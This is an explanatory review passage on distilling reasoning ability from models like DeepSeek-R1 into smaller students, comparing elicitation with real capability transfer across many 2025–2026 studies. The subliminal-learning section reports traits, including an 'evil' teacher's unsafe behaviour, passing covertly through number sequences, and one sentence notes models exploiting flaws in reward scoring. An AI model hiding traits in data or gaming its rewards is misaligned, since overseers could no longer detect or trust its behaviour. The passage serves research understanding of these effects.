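1. It trained a large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning traces grew much longer. They were hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed Chinese and English.
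2. It had people and a language model rewrite a few thousand traces in a conversational style, fine-tuned the base model on them and ran reinforcement learning again.
3. It had the resulting model write several solutions to each of a large set of problems and kept only those with correct answers. It also threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 solutions remained, and the company added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
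4. It fine-tuned six open models on these 800,000 examples. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family.

DeepSeek also trained R1 itself on the 800,000 examples, followed by another round of reinforcement learning that the six student models did not get. The students' reasoning examples therefore came from an unfinished version of R1, which scored 74.0% on AIME, compared with 79.8% for the finished model.

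The average example had about 5,400 tokens, so the students' training data totaled about 4.3 billion tokens, 29 times as many as the largest imitation dataset in Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 study. Mathematics and programming made up 92% of that text. DeepSeek also owned the teacher and could use its full reasoning traces, whereas the companies behind the leading hosted models now withhold their models' full traces.

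### Scores by student size

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
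| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests.

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024 that scored 9.3%. On GPQA, however, GPT-4o scored 49.9% and the small student only 33.8%. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%. GPQA questions require knowledge of science as well as reasoning, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store less of it. But larger students did not always score higher, as the 70B Llama student did slightly worse on AIME than the Qwen student half its size.

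Scores like these also depend on who runs the test. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested the same 7B student for *OpenThoughts*, a project that builds open datasets for training reasoning models. They got 33% on GPQA, where DeepSeek reported 49%. Their AIME result of 51% was closer to DeepSeek's. Small differences between the scores of models from different papers therefore mean little.

Newer models have since surpassed DeepSeek's students, even at the same size. Guha and colleagues' 7B student scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, gives MATH scores of 95.1% for Olmo's 7B reasoning model and 87.9% for DeepSeek's student. Olmo's model had already reached 94.4% after the first stage, in which its developers fine-tuned the base model on reasoning traces.

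### The same base model without a teacher

DeepSeek's table has no scores for the students before training, so it doesn't show how much of the gap they closed. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's own chat version of the 32B base model, can serve as a rough baseline. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other models on three of the same tests.

DeepSeek also trained the 32B base model as a control, using reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps on problems in mathematics, programming and science.

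| | Chat version | Reinforcement learning alone | Student of R1 | R1 | Share of the gap closed by the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 86% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 58% |

In 2023, broad imitation of ChatGPT had closed none of the gap on benchmarks. Here the student closed most of the gap with its teacher, and the largest share on AIME, which depends more on procedure than on knowledge. It closed 97% of the AIME gap when compared with the unfinished version of R1 that wrote the solutions.

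Reinforcement learning alone, without the teacher's solutions, achieved nearly half of that gain on AIME and GPQA and about three quarters on MATH-500. Compared with this control, the teacher's solutions added the remainder, including 25.6 points on AIME. Another team might have got more out of reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't establish what the base model could have reached without a teacher.

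Smaller models had more trouble learning to reason through reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early attempts with a 7B and a 16B model didn't meaningfully improve their AIME scores. The models' answers got longer but became repetitive. A later attempt worked with Qwen2-Math-7B, which DeepSeek chose because it was released before the first reasoning models, so its pretraining text couldn't have included their traces. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its chat version. The 7B model distilled from R1 scored 55.5%, though it started from a newer base model.

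DeepSeek concluded that, for small models, imitation takes less computation than reinforcement learning and may produce better results, although how much computation it saves is disputed. It also expected that surpassing the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### A thousand examples

Two experiments published within weeks of R1 suggested that a student model does not need a lot of traces to improve at reasoning. One would expect it to need a lot if the traces were giving it new abilities.

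Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions and had a Gemini reasoning model answer them, with its full reasoning traces, which Google's interface returned at the time. They selected 1,000 questions that were hard, varied and cleanly formatted, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the answers. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The student's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, which closed 70% of the gap with its teacher's 60.0%. At test time, the researchers raised the score to 56.7% by preventing the student from ending its reasoning and adding the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work.

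The student trained on all 59,000 examples scored 53.3% on a 30-problem test, one problem more than the 50.0% scored by the student trained on 1,000. Muennighoff and colleagues explained this by arguing that pretraining had already exposed the base model to large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained a model on only 817 examples and reported 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. Their hypothesis extends the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* to reasoning. They propose that the number of examples a model needs depends on how completely pretraining has covered the subject and how well the examples show the model how to use what it knows, given enough room to reason at length, rather than on how difficult the task is. As evidence that pretraining has changed, they point out that Meta used about twice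 as many tokens for mathematical reasoning alone in Llama 3 as for all of Llama 2's pretraining.

Some comparisons in *LIMO* are less impressive than they look. Ye and colleagues compare their model's 57.1% with 6.5% for earlier models fine-tuned on far more data. But Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a common starting point for such experiments, scored 16.7% in one group's test and 26.7% in another's with no further training, so the earlier fine-tuning probably made the model worse. The count of 817 training examples also doesn't reflect the work of selecting them. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and used R1 and other strong models to find those that even these models often failed to solve.

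A small number of examples doesn't by itself rule out transfer. A child who can already multiply and subtract may learn long division from a handful of worked examples, and the procedure is still new to them. A better test is whether the model could have reached the same level without a teacher, and DeepSeek's control allows a rough version of it:

| | Reinforcement learning alone | 1,000 Gemini traces | 800,000 DeepSeek examples |
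|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 92.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 56.6% | 62.1% |

The 1,000-example student did about as well as a model of the same size and family that had no teacher, so its gain looks like elicitation by the definitions used here. R1's student scored 22.6 points higher on AIME, so we can't say the same of its gain. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether a student trained on 1,000 examples could ever match R1's student. Their student had a weaker teacher, which may have held it back.

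Results with smaller students also limit how far "less is more" applies. Guha and colleagues list four generations of open 7B students, whose scores on AIME 2024 rose from 14.3% with 17,000 R1 traces to 29.3% with 114,000 examples, 60.7% with about a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million. A 32B student from the developers of the first 7B model, also trained on 17,000 examples, reached 63.3% in the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues. Quantity doesn't explain all of the 7B students' improvement, because the later datasets also had better questions and the last used a different teacher. But the results fit the idea that smaller students need more examples because their base models contain less for a few examples to bring out and so have more to learn.

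### Which parts of a trace matter

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged reasoning traces to find out what students learn from them. The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, and the student was again Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They took 4,618 correct solutions, altered copies of the set in different ways and trained a separate student on each. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests.

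| Training traces | Average score | Change from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 56.7% | |
| Unaltered | 66.3% | +9.6 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% | +6.4 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% | +5.3 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% | −54.0 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% | +6.3 |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1% | −0.6 |
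| Reasoning deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5% | −7.2 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% | −12.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. The claim about structure is well supported, because a student trained on shuffled steps learned nothing useful, even though every step came from a correct solution to the same problem.

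The second half goes too far. Training on wrong answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points, as Li and colleagues stress, but that is a third of the gain from training. Most of the drop comes from AIME, where the student solved three fewer of the 30 problems, so the true drop could be larger or smaller. A solution with a wrong answer may also be mostly sound, with a single mistake. When every digit in the traces was random, the student solved almost nothing. It can evidently learn from traces with many errors, but the steps have to make some sense.

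Two of the students trained on damaged traces also copied the style of a reasoning model without its reasoning. The student trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of its answers with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Another, trained on traces with two thirds of the steps missing, used such words 45 times as often as the untrained model and wrote nine times as much, yet scored lower.

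Deleting the reasoning is the most informative change for hosted models. The training examples then contained only a correct final solution with a full step-by-step explanation, which is about what a customer of a hosted reasoning model receives, and training on them lowered the student's scores. Short solutions from a public mathematics dataset did the same, reducing the MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%. Tidy explanations like those Orca's developers collected may have helped the weaker base models of 2023. The 2025 student already wrote good explanations, and it improved by training on examples in which a solver notices a mistake, abandons an approach and tries another.

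Withholding traces therefore protects a reasoning model to some extent, but a third model can still write plausible reasoning to go with the answers. *TraceForge* cites earlier work in which student models learned more from these reconstructed traces than from answers alone, and in some settings more than from the original traces.

Li and colleagues also tested the case for elicitation directly. Before fine-tuning, they measured the share of OlympiadBench problems each model solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k), with k up to 128. After fine-tuning on 17,000 R1 traces, a model scored about as well with one attempt as it had with 2 to 16 attempts before. Models that gained little from extra attempts also gained little from the traces. For example, Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 10% of the problems in eight attempts, and training barely helped it.

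Training also worked when the researchers used LoRA, a technique that earlier studies had found poor at teaching facts, to adjust fewer than 5% of the parameters. Both results suggest that training on this amount of data mostly teaches a model to use what it already has.

### Problems beyond the base model's reach

The main evidence that capability transfers is the pass@k comparison by Yue and colleagues. R1's distilled 7B model kept its lead over its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the number of attempts (k) grew, while the models trained by reinforcement learning lost theirs.

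They also examined why reinforcement learning seemed to add nothing new. On AIME 2024, nearly all the problems that their trained model could solve were ones its base model could also solve, given enough attempts. They then measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, using a quantity called perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

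Perplexity is the exponential of the imitation loss averaged over the $T$ tokens of a solution. A perplexity of 2 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions. Reinforcement learning had apparently made already likely solutions more likely. This part of the study covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

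If a distilled model still outperforms its base model when each gets hundreds of attempts, it is probably doing more than finding the base model's good solutions faster. Yue and colleagues therefore wrote that imitation "introduces new reasoning patterns". But they tested only one model distilled from R1, and the comparison favoured it in two ways.

Comparing models at equal numbers of attempts can give the distilled model more computation. In Li and colleagues' tests, a student trained on long traces wrote an average of 15,902 tokens per AIME problem, 19 times as many as the model without that training. One such answer can contain several attempts, because the student drops approaches that fail and starts again. If the ratio is similar for R1's student, it would be fairer to compare about 13 of its attempts with 256 by the base model.

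Yue and colleagues also gave the base models no solved examples in the prompt, to keep the comparison clean. They observed that base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical answers without them. LLaMA's scores on factual questions had improved considerably with a few examples, so the base models may be able to solve more problems than they did in this test.

Kim and colleagues agree that R1's student gained something its base model lacked, but they attribute it to new knowledge and deny that the student learned new reasoning patterns. The two explanations are hard to separate because a worked solution that uses an unfamiliar theorem teaches both the theorem and a way of applying it. The 600,000 solutions contain many examples of both.

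Researchers also disagree about reinforcement learning, the other half of the comparison. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) continues "Beyond the Base Model", which directly contradicts Yue and colleagues. If a well-ordered series of problems can extend a model's abilities without a teacher, some of what R1's students learned may also have been within reach of their base models.

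R1's students probably did acquire some new ability. The 32B student outscored a model trained from the same base with a long run of reinforcement learning, and the 7B student solved problems that its base model failed to solve in hundreds of attempts. Neither result is conclusive alone, but they come from different methods and both support this conclusion. The students trained on about a thousand traces show no comparable lead over models trained without a teacher, and eliciting ability the base model already had is enough to explain their scores.

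### Discarding wrong solutions

Mathematics and programming suit imitation because a developer can check the teacher's answers before training on them. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a script can compare the teacher's answer with the official one, and a guess is rarely right. Code that passes a good set of tests is probably correct. No comparable check exists for a paragraph about actor-critic methods, and the developers who imitated ChatGPT in 2023 trained on whatever it had written.

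Checking answers lets a student learn from solutions that are better than the teacher's average. If the teacher solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, 70% of the unchecked training solutions have wrong answers. If the developer instead draws eight solutions per problem and keeps only the correct ones, the chance that at least one is correct is $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%, and hardly any wrong answers remain. This may explain why the 32B student performed nearly as well as the model that wrote its solutions. A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, but a long argument with a serious mistake seldom ends in the right number.

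In experiments, however, filtering has made little difference. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions with R1 and compared several ways of choosing half of them. Student models trained on a random half averaged 64.8% on mathematics tests, while those trained on answers that a GPT model had judged correct averaged 61.4%. None of the filters they tried in mathematics, programming or science was clearly better than using every answer, so they didn't filter answers for their final dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept wrong solutions, and only 53.6% of their 1,000 examples had correct answers.

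A possible reason is that the teacher fails most often on hard problems, so discarding its failures leaves an easier set. Hard problems seem to be more useful. When Guha and colleagues selected mathematics questions by answer length, average scores were 4 points higher than with random selection. Selecting programming questions by difficulty raised scores by 6 points. Li and colleagues' experiment with wrong answers also suggests that a model can still learn from a failed solution to a hard problem. The check in the mathematics comparison was a language model's judgment, and a more reliable check might have done better.

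Checkable answers may therefore matter more at other stages. They made it possible to train the teacher, because reinforcement learning needs a dependable reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, such rewards are hard to construct for tasks like writing, where a model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring. Checkable answers also make it much harder to mistake style for ability when testing the student. In fields where checking an answer requires laboratory work, developers need a substitute, such as a protein model's confidence score for its own predictions.

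### Choosing a teacher

Guha and colleagues tested whether the strongest available model is the best teacher. They had three reasoning models answer the same questions and trained a 7B Qwen student on 31,600 examples from each.

| Teacher | Student's average on mathematics tests | Student's average on programming tests |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 71.6% | 29.5% |
| R1 | 64.8% | 27.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 49.0% | 0.5% |

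QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although R1 scores higher on many tests. R1 leads by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Switching the teacher from R1 to QwQ-32B improved mathematics results more than any of the answer filters did.

Guha and colleagues don't explain the result, but later work suggests possible reasons. *TraceForge* and *Beyond the Answer* (2026) both start from the idea that a student learns better from reasoning written in a familiar way. *Beyond the Answer* notes that a trace can reach the correct answer and still be poor training data because it skips steps, adds needless ones or uses expressions that are hard for the student to predict. QwQ and the student that Guha and colleagues trained are both Qwen models, so QwQ's traces may have been easier for that student to learn from. If so, the teachers might rank differently with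 a Llama student.

Teachers also differ in how much of their reasoning they write down. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), which compares students of many teachers, describes R1's traces as detailed and those of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models as concise. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports a case where the amount of written reasoning may have been decisive. Its students learned to carry out tasks on websites, and the best succeeded 41.5% of the time. The success rate fell to 33.6% when the training data left out the teacher's reasoning, and to 31.0% or less when the reasoning was cut off partway.

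The researchers then let the teacher think for longer, and its student succeeded only 24.4% of the time. The teacher's visible traces were no longer than before. The researchers suspect that the teacher did more of its reasoning out of sight and wrote down a summary, leaving the student less to learn from.

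## Controlled experiments of 2026 on what students inherit

The case for R1's students relies on comparisons between models that different groups trained on different data. A cleaner experiment uses the same base model and training method for every student and varies only the source or content of the training text. Researchers ran several such experiments in 2025 and 2026, mostly with small models, which need little enough compute to be trained many times.

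### Three commercial teachers and a free one

In *The Distillation Game*, Llama-3.2-3B improved greatly on the GSM8K word problems, but much of that gain may have come from drawing out ability the model already had. The commercial teachers were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and the students learned from summaries of the teachers' reasoning.

One check is what the same base model can do after different training. Meta publishes a chat version of Llama-3.2-3B, and the model card gives its scores on GSM8K and on the MATH competition problems. *The Distillation Game* also reports results for a free teacher, the 7B Qwen model trained on R1's outputs.

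| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Control, questions and answers only | 3% | 11% |
| Students of the three commercial models | 52% to 55% | 12% to 16% |
| Student of the free 7B model | about 57% | about 15% |
| Meta's chat version | 78% | 48% |

Meta's chat version scores far higher than every student. The comparison is uneven, because Meta included eight solved problems in the GSM8K prompt, fine-tuned the model much more extensively, and used some model-written text in that fine-tuning. Still, the base model can evidently score well above 55% without outputs from GPT, Claude or Gemini. Most or all of the gain on word problems is therefore elicitation, as defined here.

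The control student's 3% result fits this reading, because that student had learned to answer without writing any steps. A better control would have been trained on the base model's own worked steps.

The free teacher solves 87% of the GSM8K problems and 62% of the MATH problems. The commercial models are far stronger at competition mathematics, yet their students did no better on MATH than the free model's student. Gemini's student scored less than a point above the control on MATH. All these students stayed far below the 48% that Meta reached with the same base model, so they had room to improve. The training evidently worked badly on the harder problems, so the experiment can't show whether skill at them transfers.

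### Two teachers of the same size

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) used a task closer to office work, in which a model read a news article, wrote a short summary and assigned five labels, such as tone and urgency. The two teachers were an 8B Llama model trained on R1's outputs and Meta's chat version of the same 8B model. Both processed the same 401 articles. Chaganti then trained three copies of Qwen3-0.6B on each teacher's finished output, leaving out any reasoning. Three language models from other companies marked the summaries of 93 new articles against a checklist of eight yes-or-no questions.

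| | Checklist score |
|---|---|
| R1-trained teacher | 88.6 |
| Its students, average | 75.1 |
| Chat teacher | 68.8 |
| Its students, average | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with two or three examples in the prompt | 70.2 |

The teachers were 20 points apart, and their students were 18 points apart. The R1-trained teacher's students closed 58% of the gap, while the chat teacher's students hardly improved. Chaganti attributes the difference to the R1-trained teacher's training in reasoning, since the two teachers are the same size. But the students never saw any reasoning, so they may simply have learned to write the kind of summary they were shown. The largest difference was in whether a summary gave the reader a specific takeaway. The R1-trained teacher's students gave one 69% of the time, compared with 38% for the untrained model and 17% for the chat teacher's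 students. The chat teacher wrote vague takeaways, and its students became vaguer than before training.

A few examples in the prompt brought the untrained model to 70.2, almost three quarters of the way to the better students' score. Training on the teacher's output added the remaining 4.9 points, or 15% of the gap, so most of this gain is elicitation too. For the tone label, training didn't bring out what the untrained model could already do. The students of the R1-trained teacher chose the right label 34% of the time, about as often as the untrained model did without examples. With examples in the prompt, the untrained model got 75% right, close to the teacher's 77%.

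The checklist also measures both form and accuracy in the same summaries. The better students closed 92% of the gap on keeping to the right length but only 12% on avoiding unsupported claims. On the 22 shortest articles, 55% of their summaries were free of such claims, compared with 64% for the untrained model. One of these summaries described a presidency as an "Obama-style conflict", an idea absent from the article. This resembles Schulman's worry of 2023, because the student had learned to be specific even when the article contained little detail. The nine-point difference amounts to about two articles, though, and the study has no human ratings to check the judges against.

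### Specialists that had overfitted

*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether students inherit their teachers' overfitting, which means learning the training examples so closely that performance elsewhere suffers. The researchers used only questions and answers to turn copies of Qwen3-8B into specialists in chemistry, physics or translation between English and eight less common languages. The specialists then wrote worked solutions. The researchers kept the good ones and trained fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on equal amounts from each specialist, so the students differed only in which specialist's solutions they were trained on.

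Each model was tested on new questions of the type the specialist had trained on, other questions in the same field, and unrelated tasks in reasoning, mathematics and programming. The table gives the results for chemistry. One specialist had overfitted after all its weights were trained, while the other, with only some of its layers trained, had stayed closer to the original model.

| | Same task | Other chemistry | Unrelated tasks |
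|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 19.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| Control, trained on its own solutions | 21.1 | 59.3 | 42.0 |
| Overfitted specialist | 59.7 | 57.7 | 33.6 |
| Its student | 40.6 | 46.1 | 25.2 |
| Restrained specialist | 29.6 | 60.2 | 44.0 |
| Its student | 29.5 | 60.5 | 42.1 |

The overfitted specialist's student gained 21 points on the chemistry task and lost 17 on unrelated ones, more than its teacher lost. The restrained specialist's student gained 10 points and lost almost nothing. In translation, overfitting reduced the specialist's score on unrelated tasks from 42 to 7 and its student's to 15.

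Across all 27 pairs of scores, the rank correlation between specialist and student was 0.957. That figure overstates the effect, because some tests are easier than others and every model scores about 90 on the physics task. If the students had learned nothing and kept Qwen3-8B's original scores, the correlation would still have been about 0.76. A fairer measure compares how much each specialist and its student changed from the original model. Calculated from the published scores, that correlation is about 0.91, so the students did take on their teachers' strengths and weaknesses.

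The solutions suggest how overfitting passed from the teacher to the student. The overfitted chemistry specialist had almost stopped reasoning. Only 9% of its traces were complete, and those averaged 233 words, compared with nearly 2,500 for the original model. A student trained on such traces also learns to skip reasoning, so it does worse on tasks that require it.

Tu and colleagues got similar results when the specialists came from Intern-S1-mini, a science model, and the student was still Qwen3-8B. They describe this as inheritance across model families, but Intern-S1-mini is itself built on a Qwen3 model, so teacher and student were more closely related than that description suggests.

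The chemistry gain comes nearer to capability transfer than anything in the two earlier experiments. Qwen3-8B gained less than 2 points from its own solutions, and even Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, scored only 25.4 on the task. The test questions were new but of a familiar kind. The gain still falls short of the strict definition, because the same base model reached 59.7 when trained directly on the chemistry answers. The specialist passed on about half of what it had learned from a dataset. For someone without that dataset, the specialist's solutions would have been the only source of the skill.

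### Effort that does not follow difficulty

R1 tends to write longer traces for problems that people find harder. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked whether students trained on its outputs do the same. *Hán Dān Xué Bù* is a Chinese idiom about someone who tries to copy how people walk in the city of Handan, fails, and forgets their own way of walking.

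The researchers gave R1 and its six students arithmetic, logic puzzles and everyday judgments about causes, and compared the length of each trace with how long people had taken on the same problem. The correlation averaged 0.64 for R1 and 0.34 for the students. Chat versions of the students' base models, which had not trained on R1's traces, averaged 0.53.

The students wrote about as much as R1 in total, but their effort on individual problems correlated with R1's at only 0.32. They used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the chat versions, with a similar factor for large and small students. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students copied the length of R1's reasoning without learning when length is useful. They suggest the training objective is a cause, because reinforcement learning rewards a long trace only if it ends in a correct answer, whereas imitation training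 weights every token equally, whether it is filler or the decisive step.

That is style copying, but only with respect to effort. The students solved 90.0% of the problems on average, compared with 85.7% for the chat versions and 97.2% for R1, closing 37% of the gap in accuracy. Nobody had trained them to match human reaction times, and a model that thinks too long about an easy sum wastes computation but still gets the right answer. The chat versions are also an imperfect baseline for the students before training, because DeepSeek started five of the six from raw base models.

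### Style that improves the answers

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tested whether the style of reasoning traces is enough by itself to improve a student's accuracy. They identified the structure and wording typical of successful traces and built a synthetic dataset with the same features. Students trained on the synthetic traces did about as well as students trained on traces from reasoning models. Accuracy rose even when the researchers altered the synthetic traces to lead to wrong answers.

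Li and colleagues had found that wrong final answers reduced their student's gain by a third. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports a much smaller loss from a larger comparison, in which researchers trained the same base models on either correct or incorrect traces. In mathematics, the incorrect traces produced 94.7% as much gain as the correct ones, and the result held for different base models and two training objectives.

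The students got more answers right, so these results are not style copying as defined here, despite the title of Lippmann and Yang's paper. They are better evidence for elicitation. A trace that ends in the wrong answer can hardly have taught the student the right one, so the student must already have had much of the knowledge. From the traces it learned a way of working, such as writing at length, checking and starting again, that helped it use that knowledge.

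Some of the content may still matter. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong answers can be better training data than correct solutions written by people. One reason it gives is that many of these traces contain sound intermediate steps despite the wrong ending. The other, which is about style, is that they resemble the text the student would produce anyway. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that small students often gave the right answer after an incorrect trace, as much as 72% of the time in one set of questions. A student's correct answer is therefore poor evidence that it has learned the reasoning it displays.

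If training mostly draws out abilities the student already has, a student should be able to learn from its own successes, without a teacher. *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, a 2026 paper on small models and mathematics, reports that models from three families improved more when they trained on their own selected solutions than on solutions that a stronger model had written or revised. The revisions corrected the logic but also made the text less like the small model's usual writing. When the stronger model corrected the logic and otherwise kept the small model's style, the revised data became useful again.

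Tu and colleagues' chemistry control seems to contradict this, because it gained almost nothing from its own solutions. The difference probably lies in the base models. Small models already solve many mathematics problems, so their own attempts include plenty of good examples. Qwen3-8B scored only 19 on the specialised chemistry task, so it had few successes to learn from. A teacher is therefore needed only where the base model rarely succeeds on its own.

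### Traits in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can learn traits that are not visible in the text, contrary to what the experiments so far assume. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, though its training data never mentioned them. Nature published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

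According to Cloud and colleagues, this happens only when the teacher and the student share the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the student's weights are $\theta_0$ and the teacher's are $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any piece of text, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

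$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta \, J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta \, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that starts from different weights. The calculation covers a single step with full access to the outputs, and doesn't explain how training on sampled numbers passes on a liking for owls over a whole training run. Nature Asia reports that the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and the traits they tested simple.

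Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained students on varying amounts of numbers generated by a teacher with a particular trait, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from the same teacher without the trait. With few examples, students often acquired only an approximate version of the trait, so that a teacher that preferred tigers produced a student that preferred lions. The intended animal stood out from all the alternatives in 2 of 16 cases with 1,000 examples and in 14 with 40,000. Repeating a small set of examples didn't have the same effect as adding new ones.

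Students learned more than the teacher's preferences from its numbers. When the teacher had trained on GSM8K, its students improved on both GSM8K and MATH, while students trained on shuffled versions of the numbers improved much less. When the teacher was instructed to be evil, human annotators judged 38% of its students' answers unsafe after training on 40,000 examples, compared with 3% in the control. The training probably elicited mathematical ability the students already had, since a list of numbers doesn't teach them to solve word problems. *Beyond Owls* reported a similar gain in letter counting for students trained on unrelated instructions.

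Dong and colleagues also found effects between different model families, contrary to the 2025 result, though these were weaker and noisier. They told a Qwen model that it was GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral or Qwen, removed all such names from its output and trained a Gemma model on the rest. With enough data, the Gemma student ranked the teacher's assigned identity first in all five cases.

The effect may depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a technique that adjusts only a small part of a model. Some of the most reliable demonstrations used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the paper points out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. Dong and colleagues also trained their students with LoRA, so their larger datasets don't rule out LoRA as the cause.

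The same-base result is reassuring for a company with a hosted model, because outsiders normally can't start from the company's base model. In these experiments, students mostly inherit manner and identity from unrelated models.

### Abilities the teacher does not show

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that a student does not pick up everything in its teacher and can miss abilities that the teacher never uses, although subliminal learning might suggest otherwise. Alex Cloud, the lead author of the owl study, also co-wrote this paper.

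Researchers trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and then suppressed its Korean. A little more training on Korean quickly brings the language back after this kind of suppression, so the ability must still have been in the weights. They then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to match the suppressed model's outputs. This student learned English, but when the researchers trained it on Korean text, it learned Korean much more slowly than its teacher had relearned it, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. They got similar results with a model that could still add and subtract after they had suppressed its multiplication and division.

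A further comparison shows how much the starting weights matter. Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model and a model with random starting weights to match a teacher that had never learned Korean. Both students ended up with almost the same outputs as the teacher, but the formerly bilingual one relearned Korean far faster than the other learned it. Models that behave alike can therefore still differ in how quickly they gain a skill from further training.

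These students matched the teacher's full probabilities, not just sampled text. If the hidden ability didn't pass even then, it is unlikely to pass through ordinary answers. But the suppression has to be thorough. One technique left the arithmetic teacher able to solve 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and that teacher's student relearned the skill more easily than students of better-suppressed teachers did.

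The two lines of work are compatible because their students had different starting points. The owl-loving student started with its teacher's own base weights, so a small change to those weights in the right direction was enough. Lee and colleagues' new student had no prior training and could learn only what the teacher's outputs showed. A student trained on a hosted model's answers falls between these cases, because its base model is unrelated to the teacher but already has many abilities from pretraining. If such a student has a skill that its teacher never showed, the skill most likely came from that pretraining.

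## The 2026 dispute over what Chinese laboratories gained from American models

The experiments described so far mostly used small student models, and researchers could train a control model. In 2026 American companies and the US government accused Chinese AI companies of imitation training on a far larger scale, to build direct competitors to the models they imitated. China's government rejects the accusation. The Western specialists discussed here accept that Chinese companies trained on American outputs, but disagree about how much their models gained from it.

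### The allegations and the replies

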